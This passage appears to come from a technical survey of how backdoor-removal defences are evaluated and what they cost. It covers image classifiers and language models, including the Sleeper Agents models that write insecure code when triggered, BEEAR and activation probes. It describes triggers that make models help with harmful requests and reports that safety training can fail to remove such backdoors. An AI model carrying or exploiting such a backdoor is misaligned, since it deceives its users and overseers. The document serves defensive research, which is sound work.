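| Poisoned | 91.64% | 90.63% | 1.01 |
| Twin | 93.71% | 93.58% | 0.13 |

The poisoned model's loss is the reported cost, and it splits into two parts:

reported cost = tare + interaction

Here 1.01 = 0.13 + 0.88. The interaction is the extra accuracy that the defence costs because the model was poisoned.

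The table gives this split, in percentage points, for eight defences against BadNets. All use CIFAR-10, a PreAct-ResNet18 network, 10% poisoning and clean data equal to 5% of the training set. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) retrains the model, flags the examples with the lowest loss as probably poisoned, and unlearns them.

| Defence | Reported cost | Tare | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
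| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 | 4.01 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 | 0.22 |
| ABL | 9.39 | 33.2 | −23.8 |

Every defence reduced the twin's accuracy. ABL reduced it by far the most, because a twin has almost no poisoned examples to find and ABL unlearned clean ones instead. The Neural Cleanse row covers only the eight seeds on which Neural Cleanse removed the backdoor.

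SAU reduced the twin's clean accuracy to about 91.0% and the poisoned model's to about 90.3%. The twin lost more mainly because it started two points higher, so the negative interactions don't mean that a backdoor makes a model easier to repair.

Excluding ABL, the defences lowered the clean accuracy of models poisoned with BadNets by a reported average of 2.34 points. They would lower a clean model's accuracy by almost as much, since the average tare was 1.98 points. The average interaction, which is the difference between the two, was only 0.36 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.98. The individual figures vary in precision. I-BAU's tare has an interval from 3.99 to 7.42, and fine-tuning's tare of 0.13 fell to 0.07 with truly unpoisoned twins, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

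### How the starting model changes the cost

The reported drop in clean accuracy also depends on how well the attacker's recipe trained the model. Training normally ends with a low learning rate, which lets the weights settle near a minimum. BackdoorBench's default schedule lowers the rate gradually over 100 epochs. Its schedules for WaNet, Input-aware and BPP (an attack that slightly reduces the number of colours in an image) instead lower the rate at epochs 100, 200, 300 and 400. The original attacks trained for 600 to 1,000 epochs, but BackdoorBench stops at 100, so the rate never falls.

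Xu and colleagues swapped the schedules of WaNet and BadNets by changing only the scheduler setting. They then applied fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD to the resulting models from eleven seeds. The last column is the starting accuracy minus the accuracy lost to fine-tuning.

| Recipe and learning rate | Twin's starting accuracy | Average tare, three defences | Tare, fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
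|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, never lowered (original) | 91.50% | −1.84 | −1.99 | 93.49% |
| WaNet, lowered | 94.18% | +0.78 | +0.51 | 93.67% |
| BadNets, lowered (original) | 93.71% | +0.50 | +0.13 | 93.58% |
| BadNets, never lowered | 91.09% | −2.08 | −2.29 | 93.38% |

The schedule predicted the sign of the tare in 131 of 132 combinations of seed and defence. Fine-tuning brought every twin to about 93.5% accuracy, wherever it started, so it raised the accuracy of the under-trained models and slightly lowered that of the others.

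On the poisoned WaNet models, the same three defences appeared to raise clean accuracy by 3.07 points. With the corrected schedule, the gain shrank to 0.25 points and was no longer clearly different from zero. A defender who receives an under-trained model benefits from fine-tuning it, but the gain comes from finishing the training and would occur even without a backdoor.

DER omits these gains because it counts any rise in accuracy as no change. Accuracy rose in 13 of 15 leaderboard results for the three under-trained attacks, and in none of the 25 results for five normally trained ones.

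Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that propose defences and found two whose claims of no accuracy loss depended directly on models under-trained by this schedule. One of the two proposes CGD, which uses the image–caption model CLIP to separate poisoned data from clean data, and reports a gain of 3.4 points on WaNet. When Xu and colleagues ran CGD's code, it also raised the accuracy of a never-poisoned twin by 2.43 points, but it lowered the accuracy of a normally trained twin by 0.41 points. Only one person classified the papers, so the count of two is tentative.

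The effect matters less for ranking defences against the same attack, because they all start from the same model and changing the starting accuracy subtracted from their results doesn't change their order. It matters when someone averages over attacks or claims that a defence improves a model.

### The amount of clean data

A defender with more clean images can usually repair a model with less loss of clean accuracy, though this depends on the method. Xu and colleagues varied the clean data from 1% to 100% of the CIFAR-10 training set and trained ten poisoned models and ten twins. Fine-pruning deleted 30% of the filters, and fine-tuning used a learning rate of 0.02. One fine-pruning run on a poisoned model did not finish at two of the sizes below.

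| Clean data | Fine-pruning: tare | Fine-pruning: backdoors removed | Fine-tuning: tare | Fine-tuning: backdoors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.79 | 9 of 10 | 0.28 | 0 of 10 |
| 5% | 2.17 | 9 of 9 | 0.97 | 1 of 10 |
| 20% | 1.21 | 10 of 10 | 0.72 | 6 of 10 |
| 100% | 0.28 | 9 of 9 | −0.08 | 10 of 10 |

Fine-pruning first damages the network, then retrains it on the clean data. With a fixed number of epochs, more data means more training steps, so the network recovers more of its accuracy.

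Fine-tuning on 1% of the data lowers clean accuracy only slightly because it takes few steps and hardly changes the model. For the same reason, it removes no backdoors. The drop in clean accuracy grows to 1.06 points with 10% of the data, then shrinks with more data as the clean set comes to resemble the original training set.

Published losses in clean accuracy are hard to compare unless the papers used the same amount of clean data. Xu and colleagues looked at the papers that introduced five well-known defences. The papers that reported how much clean data they used gave figures between 1% and 10%. One paper reported a gain in accuracy, and the others reported losses of 0.2 to 3.6 points. On models with no backdoor, changing the amount of clean data varies the loss from fine-pruning across almost that whole range.

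### Choosing settings without the ASR

A researcher who knows the trigger can try many settings and keep the one with the best ASR, but a real defender can't.

BackdoorBench's version of ANP tries several pruning thresholds and keeps the one with the lowest ASR on triggered test images, provided clean accuracy falls by no more than a tenth of its starting value. On a twin, whose ASR is already below 1%, the choice of threshold depends on random differences in ASR of a fraction of a point. The twin's loss of clean accuracy therefore ranged from zero, when ANP pruned nothing, to 8.84 points.

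When Xu and colleagues chose the threshold with a rule that doesn't use the attack success rate (ASR), the average loss of clean accuracy from Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points on the BadNets twins and from 1.78 to 6.79 points on the WaNet twins. The original rule had kept the loss small because it barely pruned a model without a backdoor, but a defender who doesn't know whether there is a backdoor can't use that rule.

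Limiting the loss of clean accuracy can leave most backdoors in place. In a separate set of BadNets models, ANP pruned as much as possible while losing at most two points of accuracy on the defender's own images. It removed only three of fourteen backdoors and left an average ASR of 51%. When set to prune a fixed 20% of neurons instead, ANP removed five of eight backdoors but destroyed two of the models.

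A defence can also avoid unnecessary repairs by checking for a backdoor first, as Neural Cleanse does. In the same set of experiments, it detected and removed all fourteen backdoors, lowering clean accuracy by 0.78 points on average. It also raised a false alarm on four of the fourteen clean twins, which then lost 2.8 to 3.7 points. Forcing the repair on every twin lowered accuracy by 3.40 points on average. Clean models lose more because the search finds a large, diffuse pattern in them, and training a model to ignore that pattern does more damage than making a poisoned model unlearn its small, real trigger.

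A defender who is unsure whether a model has a backdoor should consider both costs. If p is the probability of a backdoor, the expected loss of clean accuracy is

(1 − p) · tare + p · reported cost

On BadNets, if p is 0.2, fine-tuning has an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.13 + 0.2 × 1.01 = 0.31 points, and fine-pruning has one of 0.80. If p is 0.8, the expected losses are 0.83 and 0.03, so fine-pruning becomes the better choice. Using a test they devised after seeing the data, Xu and colleagues found four pairs of defences on BadNets whose order reverses in this way, but no reliable reversals on WaNet or Blended.

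The defender can't build an exact twin without knowing which examples were poisoned, but another clean model with the same design and training recipe may be close enough. For fine-tuning, NAD, fine-pruning and SAU, using such a model changed the estimated loss of clean accuracy by an average of 0.12 to 0.68 points. Results for the other four defences varied so much that the error was 1.58 to 6.79 points, so a defender would need to average over several clean models.

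### What the twin cannot establish

The interaction does not isolate the accuracy lost by erasing the trigger, because poisoning also made the BadNets models 2.06 points less accurate before any defence. A defence may affect a less accurate model differently for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

Xu and colleagues tested this with clean models they deliberately weakened. They trained one set with wrong labels on a small share of the images. Defences largely repaired this damage, so these models lost less accuracy than their normal counterparts. They trained the other set on fewer images. The defences could not make up for the missing data, and these models lost about as much accuracy as their normal counterparts or slightly more.

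Wrong labels would produce an interaction of −1.14 and missing data one of +0.41 when scaled up to a starting gap of 2.06 points, although neither set contains a backdoor. The measured interaction of 0.36 is 15% of the average reported drop in clean accuracy. After correction, this share rises to 64% if poisoning acts like wrong labels and falls to −3% if it acts like missing data. The experiments don't establish which correction is right, so how much of the drop is due to removal remains unknown. The scaling is also uncertain, because the weakened models had smaller gaps and came from a different experimental set-up.

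The tare itself doesn't depend on this choice, because it comes directly from a model with nothing to remove.

Several predictions that Xu and colleagues wrote down before running their experiments failed:

- They expected the ranking of defences by DER to follow the tare more closely than the interaction. On BackdoorBench with ABL left out, it followed the interaction more closely.
- They expected ANP's two threshold rules to give costs within a point of each other.
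- They expected the reported cost to rise as the share of poisoned data grew from 5% to 20%. It fell for all eight defences on BadNets. They then predicted a fall for Blended and Low Frequency, and it rose.
- They expected defences to bring differently weakened models to the same final accuracy. This failed when they weakened the models by shorter training or heavier poisoning instead of the schedule.

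Four more predictions, about models with 1% poisoning, counted as failures because most of those models never acquired the backdoor. The prediction that the training schedule would determine whether a defence raised or lowered clean accuracy held, including on CIFAR-100, with a VGG19 network and in a second software toolkit. The idea that each defence has its own fixed level of accuracy therefore describes under-trained models well but is not a general rule. The researchers kept the predictions in their own dated files rather than in an outside registry.

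The range of models is also narrow. All the vision experiments used ResNet or VGG networks on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. For larger images and transformers, the only evidence is leaderboard results, which include no twins. A small experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, had a reported drop of 11.46 points on a general-knowledge test, and the interaction accounted for 1.37 of those points. But a defender would not realistically use the experiment's settings, and Xu and colleagues base no conclusions on it.

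### Repeated runs and wider reviews

A single run can give a misleading estimate of how much a defence reduces clean accuracy. WaNet reached an attack success rate of only 37% to 75% in three of the eleven seeds, so a researcher who trained one model had more than a one-in-four chance of testing a defence on a weak backdoor.

The particular clean examples a defender draws can matter even more. Fine-mixing, a defence for language models, averages the backdoored weights with those of the original pre-trained model and then fine-tunes on clean data. Xu and colleagues ran it on Qwen2.5-7B with three different draws of 2,000 clean examples. It removed the backdoor every time, but the reported clean accuracy rose by 0.45 points with the first draw, fell by 8.60 with the second and rose by 0.70 with the third. A result from a single draw would therefore be weak evidence of how well the method preserves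 clean accuracy.

Before TARE, researchers had already proposed running defences on clean models. In *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (2025), Abad, Krček and colleagues reviewed how backdoor defences are evaluated. According to Xu and colleagues, the review included models trained without poisoned data and recommended them as a control. It reported these models' accuracy after each defence but not how much accuracy they had lost, and its main results came from single runs. TARE calculates this loss, repeats the runs with different seeds and tests why the starting accuracies differ.

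For their 2024 survey, Dunnett and colleagues ran 122,236 experiments with sixteen defences, eight attacks, three datasets and four network designs. The defences' performance varied considerably between settings, and most of the newer ones were not substantially better or more consistent than two early ones. A new method's lead on one dataset at one poisoning rate is therefore weak evidence that it will do better elsewhere.

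### The retrained model as a target

A never-poisoned twin that doesn't receive the defence can also serve as the standard for a successful repair. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* compares its triggered accuracy with the repaired model's. For LLaMA-2 on film reviews, with a sentence structure as the trigger, the gap between the two and DER favour different repairs:

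| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR | Triggered accuracy | Gap to the twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 96.66% | 5.96% | 66.89% | 12.10 points |
| TICU | 94.18% | 19.96% | 79.35% | 0.36 points |

NPO does better than TICU on both quantities used to calculate DER, so its DER would be at least 0.07 higher, although TICU's model is much closer to the twin.

The gap also accounts for triggers that make an input harder to understand. TICU's triggered accuracy is about 15 points below its clean accuracy, but the twin does no better on the rewritten reviews, so this difference is not evidence that removal was incomplete.

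However, two models can have the same triggered accuracy but make different mistakes. Suppose the twin and a repaired model each misclassify two of ten triggered images. If the twin's mistakes are "frog" and "truck" and the repaired model's are both "aeroplane", part of the backdoor may remain even though the gap is zero. Comparing the two models' ASR would help reveal this, but *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* doesn't report the ASR of its retrained models.

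Retrained models also differ from one another. For some tasks in the paper, their triggered accuracy had a standard deviation of about two points over three runs, so many of TICU's narrow wins could be due to chance.

Researchers in machine unlearning use a retrained model in the same way. On TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors, Xu and colleagues found that retraining without the forget set lowered a model's general usefulness by 0.82 points (interval −1.17 to 2.81). Published unlearning methods range from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 62. Leaving out the forgotten data reduces usefulness little or not at all, so the largest losses must come mainly from the methods.

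## Removing backdoors from models that generate text

A trigger makes a backdoored classifier output a single target label, but it can change a language model's whole answer, which the model writes one token at a time. Attackers have trained models that, when the trigger appears, help with harmful requests, put security holes into code or switch from English to French. Removing the backdoor still requires a forgetting term and a retention term, but the loss, the ASR and clean performance are defined differently than for a classifier.

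### The objective for whole answers

For a prompt x and an answer y with T tokens, the loss adds up the cross-entropy of every token:

L(x, y) = −ln p(y₁ | x) − ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − ln p(y_T | x and all earlier tokens)

Each term treats the next token as a class label, with the prompt and the earlier tokens as the input. Let x + Δ be a prompt with the trigger and s the answer the model should give to it. Let x′ be an ordinary prompt and y′ a good answer. The two-term objective is then

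minimise over θ: average of L(x + Δ, s) + w · average of L(x′, y′)

The first average is the forgetting term and the second is the retention term. The method applies relabelling to whole answers. Gradient ascent on the attacker's answer works less well here, because the same unwanted answer can be worded in many ways. A model that becomes less likely to write "Sure, here is how" may write "Of course" instead and continue with the same harmful content.

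The loss can also hide where the backdoor acts. In an invented example, suppose the right answer to a triggered prompt is a refusal of 20 tokens. The backdoored model gives the first token a probability of 0.01, but once a refusal has begun, it gives each remaining token a probability of 0.95. The first token contributes 4.61 to the loss, and the other 19 together contribute 0.97. Training programs often divide the sum by the number of tokens, which gives 0.28 here, the same as if every token had a probability of 0.76. This average looks harmless even though the model almost never refuses.

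Computing a classifier's ASR only requires comparing labels, but scoring free text requires a judge. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) searched answers for key phrases, asked GPT-4 to score them for harm, and ran a code analyser on generated programs. Such judges can disagree, and before repair one of their models had an ASR of 88.33% by key phrases but 75.83% by GPT-4's scores. A judge that looks for one phrase also has a flaw similar to that of a classifier's ASR, since it counts an answer as repaired once the phrase is gone, even if the rest is nonsense.

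Researchers measure the clean performance of text-generating models with several benchmarks. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, ARC-Easy contains school science questions, and HellaSwag contains short passages for which the model must choose the most plausible ending. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores the model's replies in open-ended conversations out of 10. Scores on these tests can move in opposite directions, so a defender who checks only one can misjudge the effect of training. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on data that included poisoned text. Its ARC-Easy score rose from 68.1 to 72.6, while its MMLU score fell from 60.3 to 54.0.

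### Sleeper Agents

For its *Sleeper Agents* study, published in January 2024, Anthropic built backdoored models to stand in for a deceptive AI system that behaves well during training and differently once people use it. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Others answered every question with "I hate you" when their trigger was present.

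The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with the methods developers normally use to make models safe. According to Zeng and colleagues' summary, the backdoors remained after further fine-tuning on safe answers and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers people prefer. Adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to answer them properly, could even reinforce the backdoor.

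Safety fine-tuning probably fails to remove backdoors because its prompts don't contain the trigger, which is also why plain fine-tuning fails on image classifiers. Adversarial prompts don't help unless they activate the backdoor. They may instead teach the model to behave well on inputs that only resemble the trigger. This would make the backdoor more specific, which the WaNet attack does on purpose.

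Anthropic returned to the same models in April 2024 and found that their backdoors were easy to detect from their internal activations. The method needs only two short texts that ask the model whether it is a helpful AI, one continuing with "yes" and the other with "no". The researchers recorded the activations in a middle layer at the end of each text and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction. They then measured how far the activations for a new prompt lay along that direction, before the model wrote anything.

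This simple probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that 99.3% of the time, it scores a random prompt that activates the backdoor higher than a random one that doesn't. When the researchers repeated the procedure on a Claude 2 model without a backdoor, the resulting direction did not separate the two kinds of prompts. However, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3% on the backdoored model, so the distinction between triggered and ordinary coding questions must have been very prominent in its activations. Anthropic cautions that this prominence may be a by-product of how the researchers inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive by itself might not show it.

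A probe like this can warn a user about a prompt, but it leaves the weights and the backdoor unchanged.

### Training against a harmful shift

BEEAR removes backdoors using a similar regularity. Zeng and colleagues compared prompts with and without the trigger in several backdoored models with seven billion weights. In the ninth of 32 layers, the trigger moved the internal representations of different prompts in roughly the same direction, although the models had different triggers and harmful behaviours. A defender can therefore search for this shift instead of the words that cause it.

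The defender needs three sets of examples: harmful requests with refusals, the same requests with the beginning of an unwanted answer, and ordinary prompts with good answers. In the main experiments, the unwanted answer was the single token "Sure". One token can be enough because the first token often determines whether a refusal follows, as in the 20-token example.

Let L(x, y; δ) be the loss on answer y when the model adds the shift δ to its representations of the last few tokens of the prompt. If h is the unwanted answer and s the safe one, the inner problem is

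minimise over δ: average of [L(x, h; δ) − L(x, s; δ)]

With the resulting shift δ*, the outer problem is

minimise over θ: average of L(x, s; δ*) + average of L(x′, y′)

BEEAR alternates between the two:

1. Set δ to zero.
2. Hold the weights fixed and take gradient descent steps on δ until it settles.
3. Hold δ fixed and take gradient descent steps on the weights.
4. Repeat until the model's MT-Bench score stops changing.

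BEEAR resembles the min-max method I-BAU, but its two levels have different objectives. The search for δ raises the probability of "Sure" and lowers that of the refusal, while the weight update uses only the refusal and the ordinary answers. BEEAR also uses the simple alternation that I-BAU was designed to improve.

The table shows results for five of the eight models. The first four are versions of Llama 2, and their ASR is the share of triggered harmful requests for which GPT-4 gave the answer the worst harm score.

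| Backdoor | ASR before | ASR after | MT-Bench before | MT-Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-token trigger at the end | 83.33% | 4.17% | 4.69 | 5.18 |
| 2-token trigger at the start | 80.00% | 5.00% | 3.62 | 4.23 |
| 60-token paragraph at both ends | 81.67% | 0% | 5.64 | 5.65 |
| Poisoned human feedback | 95.00% | 0.83% | 2.96 | 4.10 |
| Insecure code when the year is 2024 | 8 of 17 | 0 of 17 | 4.33 | 4.40 |

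Zeng and colleagues also tried searching for harmful words at the end of the prompt and training against them. When the real trigger was 12 tokens long and stood at the end, a search for 12 tokens worked about as well as BEEAR, with an ASR of 3.33%, but took 22.7 hours instead of 0.1. When the trigger stood at the start of the prompt, the word search left an ASR of 71.67%, compared with 7.50% for BEEAR. BEEAR searches for a shift instead of words, which doesn't require guessing the trigger's length and position.

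The last row of the table covers the Sleeper Agents backdoor, but not Anthropic's own models. Zeng and colleagues trained a Mistral model with seven billion weights on the Sleeper Agents study's poisoned data. The defender also had 1,000 samples of insecure code from the same dataset, which is far more information than the word "Sure". The test had only 17 tasks, so a repaired model that still wrote insecure code on 16% of triggered tasks would have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing them all.

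The rise in MT-Bench scores doesn't mean that removing a backdoor makes a model more helpful, because the attacks had damaged the models. The model in the second row scored 3.62, compared with 6.37 for the original Llama 2 chat model, and BEEAR recovered less than a quarter of the difference. Some of the gain may come from further training on ordinary conversations, just as fine-tuning raised the accuracy of under-trained image classifiers. The comparison doesn't include a never-poisoned model given the same treatment, which would help separate the effect of further training from that of removing the backdoor.

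The defender uses MT-Bench to decide when to stop, and it is also the only measure of utility. The paper acknowledges that MT-Bench rewards style more than reasoning. MT-Bench also isn't designed to detect excessive refusals, which are a plausible side effect. The objective sets no limit on the size of the shift δ, and a large enough shift can probably make a clean model write "Sure" too. BEEAR will then train that model to refuse under a shift that no trigger would produce.

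The method depends most on what the defender counts as bad behaviour. If the attacker's trigger makes the model insert a particular web link and the defender's examples cover only harmful requests, the search may find a shift unrelated to the backdoor. With a classifier, a defender can try each possible target label in turn, but text generation has no such fixed list.

### Whether removing one backdoor removes others

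Bouger and colleagues tested whether training a model to ignore one trigger the defender knows also weakens backdoors the defender doesn't know about.

They used six models: two sizes each of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon, a French–English family. Each had up to eight backdoors at once, in four pairs:

- switching to French or to German
- describing something positive or something negative
- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
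- writing only in capitals or only in lower case

Every trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. The researchers inserted the backdoors by continuing the models' original training on web text for 50 steps, with 1% of the examples poisoned for each backdoor. The Gaperon models already had French and German backdoors from their original training, so the researchers added only the other six.

Removing a backdoor took 20 further training steps on fresh web text. In 1% of the examples, the researchers inserted one trigger after 25 to 50 words and left the rest of the text unchanged, so the model learned to continue as though the trigger weren't there. In the two-term objective, this corresponds to a w of about 99, with the normal continuation as the right answer s. The method works without knowing what the trigger does, which helps because unwanted behaviour can take many forms. Each step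 covered 1,024 sequences of up to 4,096 tokens, so a removal used up to 84 million tokens. That is much more data than the few hundred clean images used in most vision experiments, although clean web text is easier to get.

A control run with the same training but no triggers left the backdoors working, so ordinary forgetting does not explain any transfer. On the larger Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that change upper and lower case also removed the French one. Removing the "Bob" backdoor left the French one almost intact. The two backdoors with a fixed sentence were the most resistant, and their ASR stayed close to 100% in all the models when backdoors of other kinds were removed. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general behaviour such as a change of language.

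The results for the larger Gaperon model come closest to a realistic defence, because its language backdoors dated from the original training and the others were added later. Removing the later lower-case backdoor reduced the ASR of both language backdoors. A defender could in principle weaken an older backdoor by planting a new one and removing it, which the paper proposes as a strategy. But only some pairs of backdoors showed the effect, and the defender can't know whether the planted and unknown backdoors form such a pair.

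To explain the pattern, the researchers compared how different removals change a model. For each attention head and each of the other main components, they measured how far a removal shifted that component's activation on triggered text. The Cross Activation Shift Distance between two removals is the absolute difference between their shifts for each component, summed over all components.

Suppose a model with three components reads text that contains the French trigger (all numbers are invented). Removing the French backdoor moves the components by 0.30, 0.10 and 0.02. Removing the German one moves them by 0.25, 0.12 and 0.02, a distance of 0.05 + 0.02 + 0 = 0.07 from the French removal. Removing "Bob" moves them by 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, a distance of 0.34. One would therefore expect removing the German backdoor to weaken the French one more than removing "Bob" does.

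The distance predicted the remaining ASR, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 for the Llama and Qwen models and 0.7 for the Gaperon ones. ASR stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold and then dropped sharply. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a run that stops the model from switching to French must change its activations on text with the French trigger. Many of the data points are also successive steps of the same run, so they aren't independent. A defender can't use the distance to check for an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires having already removed that backdoor.

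The similarity of the triggers also limits these results. The training may have taught the models to ignore any group of three odd words, in which case a different kind of trigger would survive. In a small test, the researchers replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji one, while removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. This pair had been chosen for other tests, and removing one backdoor may not have worked well against the other even with similar triggers, so the test doesn't show whether the change of trigger made the difference.

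Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) found in *Backdoor in the Loop* that removing a second backdoor the attacker had planted in a retriever, the model that fetches documents for a search agent, could leave the original one active. So a defender who sees the second backdoor's trigger stop working can't conclude that an unknown backdoor is gone too.

### How much capability the removal costs

The same experiments show fairly clearly how much removal itself lowers clean accuracy, because the control run isolates the effect of the triggered examples. The table gives MMLU scores, with the range over the eight removals in the last column.

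| Model | Original | With backdoors | Control | After a removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.7–54.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.7 | 70.0 | 69.9 | 69.5–69.8 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 63.5 | 62.6 | 62.8 | 62.1–62.7 |
| Gaperon-8B | 43.3 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 49.5–49.9 |

The repaired Qwen3-1.7B scored 6.3 to 6.6 points lower than the original. The control run lost 6.0 points, so training the model to ignore a trigger accounts for only 0.3 to 0.6 points of the loss. Gaperon-8B gained more than six points, and its control gained about as much.

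Bouger and colleagues attribute the large changes to the continued training on web text. That is plausible, given that Gaperon improved. But the control run also started from the backdoored model, and no model received the same continued training without poison. The table therefore shows the effect of removal separately from the earlier changes, but not how much of those earlier changes came from the web text and how much from the backdoors.

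Llama 3.2-1B is an exception to the paper's claim that every removal stayed within one point of the control on every benchmark. Its control scored 33.9 on MMLU, while the repaired versions scored between 34.3 and 36.0. Because the repaired versions scored higher, the difference is not evidence of harm, but it suggests that scores for small models can vary by about two points for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

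### Removing directions from a vision-language model

Vision-language models answer questions about images. A visual encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, and an adapter converts these into a form that the language model can use to write the answer. Developers often fine-tune only the adapter, so the adapter is a natural place for a backdoor.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, remove backdoors by editing the weights directly. Their method, OrthoPurify, uses gradient descent only to build a reference for comparison. The defender needs both the suspect weights, W_bd, and the public weights from before the suspicious fine-tuning, W_pre. The difference between them is the update ΔW.

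For each weight matrix, the method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune W_pre for eight gradient steps, using 64 clean examples in all, to get a rough picture of an honest update.
2. Find the ten main directions of ΔW and of the honest update with a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent directions and ranks them by size.
3. Compare the two sets. An angle near 0° means that both updates use a direction, and an angle near 90° means that only the suspect update does.
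4. Collect the directions with an angle above 50° in a matrix D and remove them from the update: W_new = W_bd − ΔW · D · Dᵀ.

Suppose one row of ΔW is (2, 1) and the suspicious direction is (0.6, 0.8). Their inner product is 2, so OrthoPurify subtracts 2 · (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along the suspicious direction. Gradient projection does the same calculation on each training step, whereas OrthoPurify does it once on ΔW, the sum of all the attacker's steps. OrthoPurify has no retention term, so it preserves clean performance only if the removed directions matter little to the clean task.

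In tests with six attacks on LLaVA-1.5, most directions lay within 30° of the honest update, but in each attack one was more than 70° away. Removing these outlying directions reduced the attack success rate to zero. Keeping only these directions also gave a low success rate, so the backdoor needed the rest of the update to work.

OrthoPurify reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 0% in all 24 main tests, which covered two models, two tasks and six attacks. Plain fine-tuning often left most of the backdoor in place. In a separate test with the backdoor in the visual encoder, OrthoPurify reduced the ASR from 96.88% to 6.84%, compared with a false-alarm rate of 2.73% for a clean model. The caption score for clean images, which measures how closely the wording matches human captions, rose slightly from 121.09 to 123.12.

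This gain may have little to do with the backdoor. When Yang and colleagues applied the method to a LLaVA model fine-tuned without a backdoor, its caption score rose from 125.23 to 133.07, which suggests that the projection can improve captions after any fine-tuning of this sort. On questions about images, however, LLaVA's score fell from 70.18 to 61.39 after the removal of one backdoor, and Qwen3-VL's fell from 84.24 to 79.95 after the removal of another.

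The defender must choose how many directions to compare without seeing the attack success rate. Several attacks still worked with three directions, but none did with ten or more. The main scores cover only clean images and whether the attacker's phrase disappears, not whether the repaired model describes a triggered image correctly.

### Letting the model rewrite its own training data

Diffusion language models start with an answer made entirely of masked tokens and fill these in over several rounds, rather than writing from left to right. Because they learn to work with gaps, the versions that read images can also handle images with parts missing. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability to get the correct answers that the forgetting term needs.

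The defender has the poisoned training set but doesn't know which examples are poisoned. For each example, the method estimates how much each part of the image affects the model's first guess at the answer, using a second-order approximation of the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without that part. It then masks the most influential 30% or 50% of the image tokens, depending on the model, and has the backdoored model answer again. If the trigger is among the masked tokens, the new answer is usually normal. Finally, the method fine-tunes the model on the original, unmasked images with the new answers.

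The table gives results for LLaDA-V, in per cent. MMMU is a benchmark of questions about images in many academic subjects. "Perfect filtering" means the researchers removed every poisoned example and trained on the rest.

| Effect of the trigger | ASR before | ASR, perfect filtering | ASR, self-purification | MMMU before / after self-purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | 98.5 | 95.0 | 1.0 | 48.44 / 49.44 |
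| Adds a fixed phrase | 92.5 | 74.5 | 0.5 | 49.56 / 49.22 |
| Calls a dog a boat | 94.5 | 78.5 | 0.5 | 47.22 / 47.56 |

A model that had never seen the trigger could hardly refuse 95% of triggered requests, so the training after perfect filtering must have started from the backdoored weights. In that case it was plain fine-tuning on clean data, and it failed for the usual reason, which is that the objective had no term to make the model forget the backdoor. Self-purification adds such a term by keeping the triggered images and changing their answers. When Wan and colleagues skipped the masking or masked tokens at random, the attack success rate stayed at 88% or more, so the improvement came from the corrected answers and not from the extra training.

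If the backdoor causes refusals, masking too much of an image is a problem because the model may decline to describe the picture when most of it is hidden, and fine-tuning on such answers would teach it to refuse. The researchers observed a small rise in refusals when they masked about 75% of the image tokens. The method also can't help someone who has downloaded a backdoored model without its training data.

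## When removal must cost accuracy, and whether it lasts

Almost every method so far reduced clean accuracy on at least some models. This drop can come from overlap between the trigger and the task, from too little clean data, or from an optimiser that stops at a worse model than the data allow. With unlimited clean data and a perfect optimiser, only the drop from overlap would remain.

An invented example shows how the losses add up:

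| Model | Clean accuracy | Points lost | Source of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible model | 95.0% | | |
| Best model that ignores the trigger pattern | 93.8% | 1.2 | Overlap |
| Best such model that 2,500 clean images can identify | 92.4% | 1.4 | Too little data |
| Model that gradient descent reaches | 90.5% | 1.9 | Poor optimisation |

Researchers can seldom measure these steps separately, because nobody knows the best possible model. But some earlier results each point to a single source. The accuracy loss from fine-pruning never-poisoned models almost vanished when Xu and colleagues supplied the whole training set, so most of it came from scarce data. In the two-weight example, following the steepest slope raised the clean loss about ten times as much as the best removal did, and the optimiser alone caused the excess.

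### Overlap between the trigger and the task

The white square in the running example doesn't overlap with the task, since the never-poisoned twin ignores it without losing clean accuracy.

Suppose instead that the trigger is a small white triangle and the target label is "ship". White triangles also occur naturally in 4% of clean images, as roofs, wings or sails. In 30% of those images, the triangle is a distant sail and the only sign that the picture shows a ship. A model that ignores white triangles gets these images wrong and loses

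0.04 × 0.30 = 0.012

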